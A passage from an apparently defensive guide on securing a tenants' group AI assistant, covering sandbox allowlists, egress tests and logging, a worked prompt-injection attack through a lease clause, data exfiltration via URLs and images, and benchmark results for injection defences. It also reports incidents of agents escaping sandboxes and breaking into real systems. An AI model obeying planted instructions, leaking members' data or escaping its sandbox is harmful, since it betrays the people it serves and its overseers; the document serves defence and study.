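An allowlist also depends on the operator knowing what the sandbox can reach. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that agents without direct internet access had reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in an internally hosted software package service that they were allowed to use. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that an environment used by Anthropic and its evaluation partner was online although the prompt described it as offline, and that models broke into real organisations' systems during what was meant to be a simulated exercise.

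The OpenAI case is a reason to limit what a permitted service can itself reach. A package service that downloads packages on demand needs an internet connection, and a flaw in the service can give the agent access to that connection. If the service holds only preloaded copies and has no connection, an agent that takes it over gains no internet access. The simplest solution for the tenants' assistant is to have no package service. Rent calculations need a short, fixed list of packages, which the group can build into the container's read-only image on a different machine. The posting service should be able to contact only the forum.

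The Anthropic case is a reason to test the connection from inside the sandbox. A configuration file shows only what someone intended, and telling an agent in its prompt that it has no internet access doesn't disconnect it. Anthropic says that carefully checking every route to the internet before the evaluations began is among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Agents may well find a gap that the operator misses. O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, found that recent Claude models reached outside deliberately weakened sandboxes in a fifth to a third of scenarios designed to tempt them.

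For the tenants' assistant, a test script can run in a new container every time the server starts and once a day after that. It should try to do the following:

- contact an outside server by name, and again by its numerical address under both the older and the newer internet addressing systems (IPv4 and IPv6), because administrators sometimes block one and forget the other;
- look up the name of an outside site;
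- contact the server that holds the agent loop and the members' records;
- contact another machine on the university's network, where printers and file stores often trust any computer on campus.

All of these attempts should fail. The group should control the outside server so that it can check that nothing arrived. If only the reply is blocked, the attempt looks like a failure from inside the container, even though the outgoing message may have got through with data in it. If any attempt succeeds, the assistant should stop accepting documents until somebody has found the cause. The group also has to check that the permitted connections work, because the attempts would also fail if the network were broken.

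The operator should also log every outgoing connection, including those the proxy refuses. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Anthropic says real-time monitoring of its evaluation logs would have helped it find the open connection sooner.

A useful log entry would contain the time, the session, the tool, the destination, the amount of data sent and whether the proxy allowed it. It should leave out the content of the data, because storing that would make the log another archive of members' affairs. Refused connections are the most informative entries. A rent calculation needs no network access, so one attempt to connect from the Python container justifies ending the session. Some packages look for updates when they start, so the group should switch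 that off first to avoid false alarms. The software has to end the session itself, because nobody will be reading the log on a Friday night.

Logs are much less useful when data leaves by a permitted route. Anthropic warns that if a planted instruction leads an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. In the Cowork case, an entry for api.anthropic.com would have looked like all the others. An unusually large upload might have stood out, but a single letter would probably have been too small to notice.

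### The assistant's allowlist

Each part of the assistant needs its own list of network destinations it may contact. With one shared list, a Python script could contact the forum just because the posting service has to.

| Part of the assistant | May contact | Reason | What this still permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python and the document reader | Nothing | They work on files that are already in their containers | Their output goes back to the agent loop, and the model can pass it to another tool |
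| Page fetcher | Fixed pages on the housing ministry's site and the public database of laws | Current rent caps and the text of the law | The sites can see which pages it requests; whatever text is on the pages enters the context window |
| Page fetcher | Fixed pages on a national tenants' federation's site | Explanations in plain language | The same, including visitors' comments if the pages have any |
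| Agent loop | The model provider's function for generating text, with the group's own key | The agent can't work without a model | The provider receives the whole context window; the loop can spend money up to the account's limit |
| Posting service | The forum's function for adding a reply, in the thread the member chose | Members want to share answers | It can publish anything in the context window under the assistant's name |

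The script in the first row can run without a network because the agent loop runs outside the sandbox. The loop passes the script its input and collects the result through the container software.

The page fetcher has a list of allowed pages, rather than just allowed sites, because a web address can carry data. If the fetcher accepted any address on the ministry's site, a deceived model could add part of a lease to the address as though it were a search term. Web addresses can usually be at least 2,000 characters long, so ten requests could copy a 20,000-character lease into the site's records. With a fixed list of 200 pages, each request reveals only which page the model chose. That is at most log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, which is less information than two letters of the alphabet can hold. Sending a whole lease would take thousands of requests, and the software can stop a session after twenty.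 Twenty requests could still spell out a surname, but only to someone who can read the ministry's server records.

The fetcher should check the full address before it contacts the proxy. The proxy then needs to check only the site, so the group does not have to decrypt traffic. The fetcher is a short program the group wrote, so it could have a bug. If it does, the proxy's list of sites still limits the damage.

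Because the pages are fixed, the assistant can't follow a link to a new court ruling or search the web. When a member needs another page, she can save it and upload it as a document. If several members ask for the same page, somebody in the group can read it and add it to the list. Neither the assistant nor the members themselves should be able to add pages.

Access to the model provider needs the most careful rule after the forum's. The loop's own software should build each request with a fixed key and a fixed function, so that no document can supply a different key, as happened in the Cowork attack. The group also has to keep the provider's web search switched off. Those searches run on the provider's servers without passing through the group's proxy, so the model could put a member's details into a query without leaving any trace in the group's network log. A spending limit on the account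 caps the cost if the agent gets stuck in a loop.

The forum is the riskiest entry because the assistant needs to publish text there. The posting service can check the thread, limit the length and allow only one post per session. But checking the destination can't distinguish a rent calculation from the member's medical history, since both would go to the same address, with the same token, as a reply in the thread she chose.

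## What prompt injection is and why tools make it dangerous

A member of the university group might upload a document in which her landlord has put an instruction to publish her medical history. Nobody in the group would give the assistant that instruction, but the landlord could give it through the document without having an account. This is indirect prompt injection, because the instruction arrives in content the agent reads, whereas in direct injection the person using the agent types it.

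The name "prompt injection" came into use in September 2022. Riley Goodside asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence was an instruction to ignore the request and write something else, and GPT-3 followed it, even when the prompt warned that the text might contain such tricks. Willison (2022) proposed the name the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. (A Twitter user had used the phrase that May, but it didn't catch on.) Three days later a recruitment startup released a bot that replied to any tweet about remote work, and strangers soon got it to reveal its instructions and threaten the president.

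*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text where a model will find it later, such as on a web page or in an email, and so reaches other people's sessions. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications built on GPT-4. In one case, text that was invisible to a person reading a web page still influenced the Bing assistant reading the same page.

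### Jailbreaks, SQL injection and misinformation

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to break the rules its maker trained into it. A member who coaxes the assistant into drafting a threat to her neighbour has jailbroken it. Willison (2025) complains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that developers who confuse the two ignore prompt injection, because they assume the worst it can do is embarrass the model's maker with a rude or dangerous answer. Usage varies, though. Google, for example, describes direct injection as what happens when a user "jailbreaks" a chatbot.

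Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't necessarily help against injection. "Include the tenant's circumstances in the summary" is a reasonable request if the tenant makes it. It becomes an attack when her landlord writes it, and the wording may not reveal who did.

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to a database. If the forum's search box inserts a visitor's text directly into a SQL command, a visitor who types SQL can change the command and perhaps delete the list of members. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance and send the visitor's text separately. The database then treats that text as a value, whatever it contains, which is a guarantee in the sense used earlier.

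In 2022, Willison hoped language models could similarly have one input for instructions and another for data. One OpenAI model already had two such inputs, but instructions placed in the data input could still take it over. By April 2023, he thought real separation was extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the architecture of the time. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a database engine handles commands and values differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token (a short piece of text) from the tokens so far. He therefore considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous, because it leads security engineers to expect a similar fix.

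An injected instruction changes the assistant's task, whereas plain misinformation can make the assistant do the requested task wrongly. If a web page gives last year's rent cap as this year's, the assistant may post a wrong figure while doing exactly what the member asked. The distinction is less clear when a false statement has the effect of an order. For example, a lease might falsely state that the tenant has agreed to have her details published. That sentence contains no command, but a model that treated it as true might publish them.

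### One clause in a lease

Suppose a forum member has fallen behind on her rent because of an illness. She uploads her lease and a doctor's letter, asks whether the landlord may charge a late fee, and asks the assistant to post a general answer in the forum's thread on fees. A clause near the end of the lease, which most people would skip as boilerplate, requires any summary of the agreement to also describe the tenant's current circumstances, as shown in any accompanying papers.

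1. The software copies both files into the session's input folder. The file permissions allow this, because she uploaded the files herself.
2. The document reader turns the lease into plain text. Font size and colour disappear, so a clause in tiny grey print now looks like every other clause.
3. The agent loop adds the lease and the doctor's letter to the context window, after the group's standing instructions and the member's question.
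4. The model works out the answer and begins to draft the post. The group's instructions forbid personal details, but the clause requires them. The model may ignore the clause, warn the member about it, or treat it as part of what a proper summary needs.
5. If the model follows the clause, it writes a tool call containing a correct answer about late fees and two sentences about her illness.
6. The posting service checks that the thread is the one she chose, that the text is short enough and that this is the session's first post. It then attaches the forum token and publishes.

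Her landlord can now read about her illness on the forum, even though the sandbox worked throughout. No program opened a forbidden file or contacted an unlisted address, and the log contains one ordinary, authorised post. A current model would probably ignore such a clumsy clause most of the time, but an attack with a better-written clause would follow the same steps.

Without tools, the same clause would do much less damage. A chatbot that followed it would add two odd sentences to an answer that only the member sees, and she already knows she is ill. An agent with the posting tool would disclose her illness to other people, and she couldn't undo that.

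### Sources, sinks and the three-part condition

Security engineers often analyse such a path in terms of a source and a sink, and OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) applies this method to agents. An attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In the example, the document reader is the source and the posting service is the sink.

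| Part of the assistant | As a source: who can influence the model through it | As a sink: what a deceived model can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Document reader | Landlords, letting agents and anyone else whose file a member uploads | Very little, since it only reads this session's files |
| Page fetcher | Editors of the listed pages, and visitors who comment on them | Reveal which of the listed pages it chose |
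| Python | Nobody directly, though its results can repeat text from a document | Waste a few seconds of processor time |
| Posting service | Nobody, since it returns only a confirmation | Publish anything in the context window |
| Answer shown to the member | Nobody | Mislead her, or leak data through her browser |

The last row is easy to miss because the answer isn't a tool call. Willison points out that an image, or a link for the user to click, is enough to carry data out. Injected instructions could make the model include an image in its answer, with an address that points to an outsider's server and contains part of the doctor's letter. If the assistant's web page displays images, the member's browser requests the image automatically, and the server's owner receives the text. Her browser runs on her phone or laptop, outside the sandbox, so the group's allowlist doesn't apply to it.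 The group should display answers as plain text, with links only to the pages on its fixed list.

New tools can also create a source where there was only a sink. The assistant can't currently read the forum. If it could, an instruction it had copied from one member's lease into a post might influence the next member's session. Greshake and colleagues warned of this kind of worm spreading through assistants that both read and send email.

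For the theft of data, Willison has a simpler test, which he calls the lethal trifecta. An agent is exposed if it combines three things:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could control;
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out.

In the lease example, the tenants' assistant meets all three conditions. It would be safe from this particular theft if the doctor's letter were absent, if the group had written every word the model reads, or if the assistant couldn't post. A single tool can meet all three conditions, as in Willison's example of a GitHub tool server that let an agent read problem reports filed by strangers, access private projects and publish proposed changes. Users also combine tools from different suppliers, none of whom can see the whole combination.

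The test covers only data theft. An attacker who wants to mislead the member needs the assistant to read untrusted content and the member to trust its answer. Greshake and colleagues list wrong summaries, hidden sources and undeclared advertising among the possible harms. A landlord's document could lead the assistant to call an unlawful fee lawful without any private data leaving the conversation. An agent that can delete files or spend money can also do harm without leaking anything.

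### Attacks that resemble office email

According to OpenAI, early attacks could be as simple as editing a Wikipedia article to include instructions for AI agents, and models that had not seen such text in training often followed those instructions. As models improved, the attacks that work best in practice came to resemble social engineering, which is deceiving people into giving away access or information.

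OpenAI's example is an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. It reads like a colleague's follow-up to a meeting about a restructuring, with a list of routine tasks, one of which is to find an employee's name and address in the inbox. The email then claims that the assistant is authorised to handle such records and should submit them to a "compliance" system, which the attacker presumably controlled. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time.

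That figure is for one email and one request. The user had asked for deep research on the day's emails and told the agent to check every source that could supply information about her new employee process. The email was about that process, so following it looked like being thorough. A narrower request might have given a lower rate, and OpenAI doesn't report the number of runs. Still, the example shows that a successful injection can look almost entirely like ordinary work. The same was true in Anthropic's phishing exercise, where the theft was one step in a routine procedure.

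It also shows why filtering is difficult. Some companies sell "AI firewalls", classifiers that label incoming text as malicious or harmless before the agent reads it. OpenAI says these usually miss fully developed attacks, because the classifier would have to recognise a lie, often without the necessary context. A filter examining the lease would need context showing that the doctor's letter was private, the forum was public and the member hadn't agreed to the disclosure.

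### Attempts on the live web and evidence of harm

In April 2026 Google published a study of prompt injections in Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages. Its researchers first searched for common phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. Most of the hits were harmless, because articles about prompt injection quote examples of it. The researchers then had Google's Gemini model judge whether each passage was out of place on its page, and people reviewed the results.

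Many of the real prompt injections Google found were meant to change an assistant's tone, add context to a summary, promote a business or keep AI agents away. Google found only a few attempts at data theft, which were unsophisticated. It also found several instructions to delete the files on a user's machine, but thought they were unlikely to work. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the starting number.

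Google's search probably makes attackers look less skilled than they are, because it finds only well-known phrases. It would miss both the restructuring email and the clause in the lease, and Google acknowledges that it could miss unusual wording. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and contains no private emails or uploaded leases.

*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives a more alarming account. It describes 22 techniques that attackers had used on live web pages, with aims that included making unauthorised payments, leaking contact data and deleting databases. One page advertising a scam contained 24 separate attempts to make an AI system approve the advertisement. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Forcepoint, another security company, also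 found live injections in its own search.

All three companies sell or develop defences, but their basic finding seems solid, since anyone can inspect a web page. It is much less clear what happened when an agent read those pages. Unit 42 ranks attacks by the attacker's intent because it has little information about which ones succeed. It calls the technique "actively weaponized" but knows of no confirmed case of an attack like the one on the scam page getting past a deployed advertisement checker.

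Researchers have shown more directly that injection works on products in use. In June 2025 Willison listed 17 products and services affected by attacks of this kind, three of them from the previous few weeks. He later described how the security company PromptArmor used a poisoned web page to make Google's Antigravity programming tool collect a user's credentials and send them out. The Cowork attack described earlier is another example. These cases prove that the attacks were possible in real products at the time, though not that criminals used them. The suppliers promptly fixed almost all of the flaws on Willison's list, usually by blocking the route attackers used to extract data, though the models could presumably still be deceived.

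OpenAI perhaps has the best view of a deployed agent. In March 2026 it said that most of the attacks on ChatGPT that it knows of try to extract secret information from a conversation, and that most fail because the model refuses. OpenAI says the attacks rarely convince the model, and that the company has a further check for when they do. It gives no counts and doesn't say whether any user lost data. It is also less likely to notice a quiet theft than a failed attempt.

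### The case against relying on the model alone

If most attacks fail because the model refuses, the group might be tempted to choose a good model and leave it at that. The argument against doing so has three premises:

- Instructions and data reach the model in one sequence of tokens.
- Training changes how likely the model is to obey an instruction in the data, but it enforces nothing.
- Attackers can write into the data and try again.

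#### One sequence of tokens

The sequence contains the role labels described earlier, and software can remove any that a landlord forges in a document. A model could in principle learn to treat the labels as decisive.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined how models use these labels. They placed identical passages of neutral web text inside each of five role markers and trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal state, to recognise the role. Only the markers differed, so the probe had nothing else to rely on. They found that writing style and markers affect the same internal features, and that style dominates when the two conflict. Text that sounds like a user can therefore influence the model as a user's message would, even inside a marker for tool results. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language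 Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly describes role labels as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary.

A better objection is that designers could change the model itself so that every token carries a mark of its origin that the text can't alter. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) cites two 2025 designs that separate instructions this way, Instructional Segment Embedding and ASIDE. *Heads of Security* (October 2026) reported that learned gates on attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, make the model more robust. Such designs weaken the premise because the model no longer has to infer where a sentence came from. But if the model has only learned to take the mark into account, it may still sometimes give the content too much weight, so the greater robustness is a measured rate rather than a guarantee.

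Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, claim to prove that no mechanism inside an ordinary model can prevent injection perfectly. Part of their proof concerns how well anything could tell trusted from untrusted text by looking at the model's internal representations. If the two kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

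P = ½ (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the two sets of representations differ. It is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. At 0.98, even the best possible classifier would be wrong 1% of the time. The error reaches zero only without any overlap. The proof also relies on the fact that a model which pays any attention to the lease while deciding on a tool call lets the lease contribute to that decision.

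The result is weaker than it sounds. The overlap is certain for single words, since "you" has the same initial representation in an instruction and in a lease. Later stages of the model add context, and Pant and colleagues only assume an overlap there. The result also shows only that the error rate is above zero, and it could be one in a billion. Finally, they call it impossible to guarantee that a model's decisions about tools depend only on what untrusted text means, regardless of how someone has encoded it. A model with that property could still follow the clause in the lease, because the clause deceives the model through its meaning.

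They also exempt models that process trusted and untrusted text separately, or that block untrusted text from reaching decisions about tools. So the shared sequence is a feature of common models and could change. Complete separation would limit the assistant, which has to take the rent from the lease before it can calculate anything. For now the group uses a provider's model and can't rebuild it.

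#### Training without enforcement

OpenAI's experience with ChatGPT is the best evidence that training can help protect models against prompt injection. The blunt attacks of 2023 have become much less effective, and OpenAI expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a person does. On this view, demanding a guarantee that a model can't be fooled holds it to a higher standard than employees, whom organisations trust even though a good liar can fool them.

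The comparison with employees is fair, but it supports limiting agents as well as trusting them. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Her employer trains her and expects some customers to lie to her, so its software also caps the refunds. The secretary faces legal and social consequences if she publishes a doctor's letter, and she deals with only a few people a day. The assistant could make the same mistake in every session where the same clause appears.

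A low rate of successful injections may be acceptable when the damage is small and easy to correct. The group can probably tolerate a planted comment that occasionally makes the assistant recommend one explanatory page over another, but it can't accept even occasional publication of medical details.

#### Repeated attempts

A landlord has fewer chances than a laboratory attacker. He may not know that the assistant exists, and he can't see why an attempt failed. David C expects that attackers will need to refine their method, and he advises operators to look for failed tool calls, which may reveal an attack early.

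This kind of monitoring helps when an attacker has to experiment on the real system. But the landlord, or somebody who sells him a template, can practise on a similar assistant built on the same commercial model. A letting agency that puts one clause into 300 leases also gets many attempts without doing anything suspicious. When the model ignores the clause, it makes no failed tool call, so the log looks normal. Repeated attempts therefore still help an attacker, as the benchmark figures for Claude Opus 4.7 suggested, though a single lease allows far fewer of them than a benchmark does.

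#### What survives the objections

An operator that uses an ordinary model can't guarantee what the model will do after it reads hostile text, so anything that must never happen needs a limit outside the model, which no wording can change. The objections rule out only the sweeping version of the argument. Training reduces the number of successful attacks, a future architecture may separate instructions from data more firmly, and many attackers will never get a hundred tries.

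David C adds that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use of a language model. He also passes on a rule of thumb, from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose text it is processing. Under this rule, while the assistant has the landlord's lease in its context window, it should be able to do only what the group would let the landlord do, which doesn't include reading a tenant's medical letter or posting to the forum in the association's name.

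## How well models and detectors resist injected instructions

Limits outside the model determine how much harm an injected instruction, such as the clause in the lease, can do. How often it works depends on the model that reads it. To make these attacks succeed less often, developers train models to rank instructions by source, operators mark untrusted text in the prompt, and separate detectors screen what the agent reads. All three defences rely on a model's decision, so their success rates can be measured but not guaranteed. Published attack success rates against such defences range from under 1% to over 95%, partly because some testers tried much harder than others.

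### What each defence changes

At each step of the loop, the model assigns probabilities to what it might write next. In shorthand, it calculates

P_θ(a | s, u, o),

the probability of an action a, given the standing instructions s, the member's request u and the text o that a tool returned. The symbol θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In the lease example, a is a forum post containing the member's medical details, and o includes the clause that asks for them.

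To train a model to resist injected instructions, the developer collects examples in which a tool result contains a planted instruction, then adjusts the weights θ so that the model becomes more likely to ignore it. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that such methods often use preference learning, which raises the probability of a good response relative to a bad one. Wallace and colleagues proposed a well-known ranking, the instruction hierarchy, in 2024. It gives text from tools the lowest privilege, as *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) notes.

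Marking changes how tool results appear in the prompt without changing the model's weights. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) describes a version in which software puts each tool result between special symbols and adds an instruction not to obey anything inside them. Another version, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after each tool result, so that the request is the last thing the model reads before it acts. Both require only a few lines of code and some extra tokens. But the marks are just text, and the weights still determine how much they affect the model's behavior.

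A detector typically uses a small classifier to score text before the agent reads it. If the score is too high, the software withholds the text or stops the agent. When this works, the agent never reads the injected instruction. Some detectors use the language model itself. MELON, for example, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the tool results. If both runs make the same tool calls, the tool results probably caused them, since the second run did not include the user's request.

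*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect injection, also includes a defence that paraphrases incoming text and removes anything resembling a command. This would be a poor choice for the tenants' assistant, because most sentences in a lease set out what somebody must do, and the defence could remove the terms the member wants to know about.

### AgentDojo's tasks and scoring

An attack success rate depends on what the researchers count as an attempt. An attempt may be one document that the agent reads once, or a whole scenario in which the attacker can try a hundred documents and needs only one to work. Counting by scenario gives a much higher rate for the same model.

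Many studies use AgentDojo, a test environment that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built from four simulated settings. They are an office workspace with email and a calendar, the workplace chat service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. The original version has 97 ordinary tasks and 27 attacker goals. Each task is paired with every goal in the same setting:

| Setting | Ordinary tasks | Attacker goals | Test cases |
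|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives a total of over 900 combinations for AgentDojo.

In a banking case, the user might ask the agent to pay a bill stored in a file that also contains a planted instruction to send money to the attacker. The agent reads the file and calls tools that change the simulated accounts. Afterwards, one small program checks whether the agent paid the bill, and another checks whether the attacker received money. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

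The two checks produce three figures. Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which it completes the task without harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. An agent that refused every request would score 0% on the last measure, so the attack success rate means little without the other two figures.

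An attack can also succeed while the agent still completes the user's task. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) describes an agent that sends a report to the user's supervisor, as asked, and also to an attacker. Similarly, the clause in the lease leaves the member with a correct answer about late fees along with the disclosure. If the university group tested its assistant only by checking the answers, it would count that session as a success.

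The original results are now mainly of historical interest. The strongest generic message, which told the model that another task had to come first, succeeded in 47.7% of cases against GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. A detector reduced attack success to 8%, but it raised so many false alarms that the agent completed noticeably fewer ordinary tasks. The effect of wording is still instructive. Addressing the model or the user by the wrong name cut the success rate roughly in half, and choosing the best of four wordings for each case raised it considerably. If small changes in wording matter this much, a test with one fixed wording is a poor measure of how well a model resists an attacker who can try others.

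### Attackers who know the defence

Testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks mostly measures whether it recognises attacks that existed when the set was compiled. Developers can tune the defence against those attacks. In actual use, an attacker can study the defence before choosing an attack.

He and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive attacks on seven existing defences. On a small open model, the highest success rate against each defence averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. Part of that difference may come from the choice of cases, because they ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but, to save money, ran the adaptive ones on only 40, which they had selected as vulnerable.

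Case selection can't explain the much larger gap that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, reported. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences, ten of them against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. All their attacks followed the same loop. The attacker proposes a text, scores how close it came to the goal, keeps the most promising candidates and uses them to write new ones. The team ran this loop in four ways:

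- Gradient methods use a model's internal calculations to work out which changes to the text would help.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacker model by rewarding it for texts that come close to the goal.
- Search has a language model rewrite the best earlier attempts, much as a breeder selects plants.
- Human red-teaming relies on people, in this case more than 500 entrants in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

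The success rate exceeded 90% against most of the 12 defences, although the developers of most had reported rates near zero. These are the results for the defences tested on AgentDojo:

| Defence | Method | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by its source | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model | 96% |
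| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Screen text with a detector | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a detector | 71% |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the agent | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

Against AgentDojo's fixed attacks, the two marking defences had held success rates to as little as 1%, and MetaSecAlign's reported rate had been 2%. Many of the successful injections contained nothing that looked hostile. They presented the attacker's task as a routine step that the user's task required, which explains why repeating the user's request didn't help.

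Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, so these percentages don't mean that 95% of malicious documents succeed. Their search attack on the detectors had access to each detector's confidence score, and their reinforcement-learning attack gave the attacker five attempts per session and ran 32 sessions for each case. A landlord with one lease has far fewer resources. The tests also used different benchmarks and models, so the results don't rank the defences. They do show that a defence with a near-zero attack success rate on fixed attacks can still fail against a determined attacker.

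Human attackers can be harder to resist than automated attacks. On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search attack succeeded in 69%, while the human competitors collectively succeeded in all of them.

Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, and most of the planted text that Google found on the web was unsophisticated. For the tenants' assistant, false alarms may be the bigger problem. Suppose one uploaded document in 1,000 contains an injection, and a detector catches 90% of injections but flags 2% of harmless documents. In 1,000 uploads, it would catch 0.9 attacks on average and raise about 20 false alarms, so members would soon learn to ignore it. A stricter setting would catch more attacks but raise more false alarms, and legal documents full of "shall" and "must" could well trigger more of them than ordinary text does.

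### What fifteen rounds reveal

The models in those 2025 tests are now old. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its benchmark has 21 scenarios, including 11 about indirect injection and six about leaks of private data. In each battle, an attacker model gets up to 15 rounds. The attacker keeps a record of its earlier attempts and the responses to them, but the defending model starts every round with no memory of earlier ones.

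| Defending model | Attacker succeeds in round 1 | Attacker succeeds within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Each row is based on 315 battles. The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives a slightly higher range for 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%. The rates were still rising at round 15, when the team stopped to limit computing costs. Two of these models would have had perfect scores in a one-round test.

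The contrast is partly a product of the design, since the team revised scenarios so that attacks could succeed over several rounds. The models also had no working tools, so an attack succeeded if it produced a forbidden output, such as a secret or a wrongly approved application. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often attacks would succeed against a deployed agent. The comparison between round 1 and round 15 is still valid, because both figures come from the same battles.

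The models' results differ greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. In a repeat test of a scenario about keeping a password secret, attackers beat Opus in 30 of 60 battles, GPT-5.4 in 6 and Gemini in 3. In a scenario with forged changes to reviewers' scores, they beat Gemini in 26 of 60, GPT-5.4 in 1 and Opus in none. The model with the best average may therefore be the worst for a particular job, so the university group can't choose a model from the average alone.

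Jain and colleagues also tried a kind of marking, a paragraph of instructions to trust the main task over later additions that contradict it. Over six scenarios, the attack success rate fell from 40.7% to 25.9%. In two scenarios, attacks that relied on forged authority fell from 13 and 10 successes in 45 battles to none. In the password scenario, attackers won 18 of 45 battles both with and without the paragraph. That makes sense, because a model can leak a secret without accepting a contradictory claim about its task.

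Memory helped the defender in another experiment, where attackers succeeded in 57.4% of battles against models that started afresh each round and 31.5% against models with memory of earlier rounds. The tenants' assistant deletes each conversation, so the model has no record of recent attempts to trick it. Deletion is still the better choice, because saved conversations would reintroduce planted instructions and members' private details into later ones.

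### Reasoning about the user's task

He et al. argue that older defences fail because they check whether a text looks like an injection. An attacker can keep rewording the text until it doesn't look like one. They propose checking instead whether the agent's next action follows from the user's request, which the attacker's rewording doesn't change.

RETA trains a model to resist injected instructions in two stages. First, an attacker model generates injections against an unprotected model and earns extra reward for strategies that earlier attacks haven't covered. Without that extra reward, the attacker tends to reuse one trick, and a defender trained on its output learns to resist only that trick. In the second stage, the defending model practises on the collected attacks and is rewarded for rejecting the attacker's task, completing the user's task and writing out its reasoning about how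 its actions relate to the user's task.

When it reads the clause in the lease, such a model would check whether answering a question about late fees requires the member's medical history. It should conclude that it doesn't, whether the clause is written as an order, a footnote or a polite request.

Six kinds of adaptive attack each succeeded less than 10% of the time against RETA. The averages were 2.92% and 3.75% on two small open models, which kept most of their usefulness. Older defences did far worse in the same study. But the rate for each attack comes from 40 cases, so one extra success changes it by 2.5 percentage points. Three successes in 40, or 7.5%, would be compatible with a true rate of about 20%. The same team designed the defence and ran the attacks. Most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had looked good in their developers' own tests, so RETA's results need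 confirmation from other people trying to break it.

The model reasons about the user's task with the attacker's text in its context window, so an attacker can argue that the harmful action is part of the task, as attackers did in the texts that beat prompt sandwiching. If the member had asked for a complete summary of her situation for the forum, the clause would be harder to dismiss, and the right answer would depend on what she meant by "complete".

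Nor can the model simply ignore every instruction in the documents. The ministry's page might tell readers to subtract service charges before they apply the rent cap, and the assistant gets the sum wrong if it doesn't comply. AgentDyn, a newer benchmark that *StepGuard* (2026) uses, includes helpful third-party instructions of this kind, along with longer tasks. A defence that does well on AgentDojo by ignoring all instructions in tool results would presumably do worse there. (Some systems give the question about the user's task to a separate program that checks each tool call, which raises different issues about who approves an action.)

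### Figures for current models

Model developers now train against automated attackers on a large scale and publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. A published rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the attacker had, whether the attacks adapted and which safeguards were on. The last column lists what an operator should check in the full card before relying on the figure.

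| Model and test | Attempts | Attack success rate | Still to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan's injection benchmark | 1 | 0.2% | Safeguards |
| Claude Opus 5, same benchmark | Up to 15 | 2.0% | Safeguards; whether later attempts built on earlier ones |
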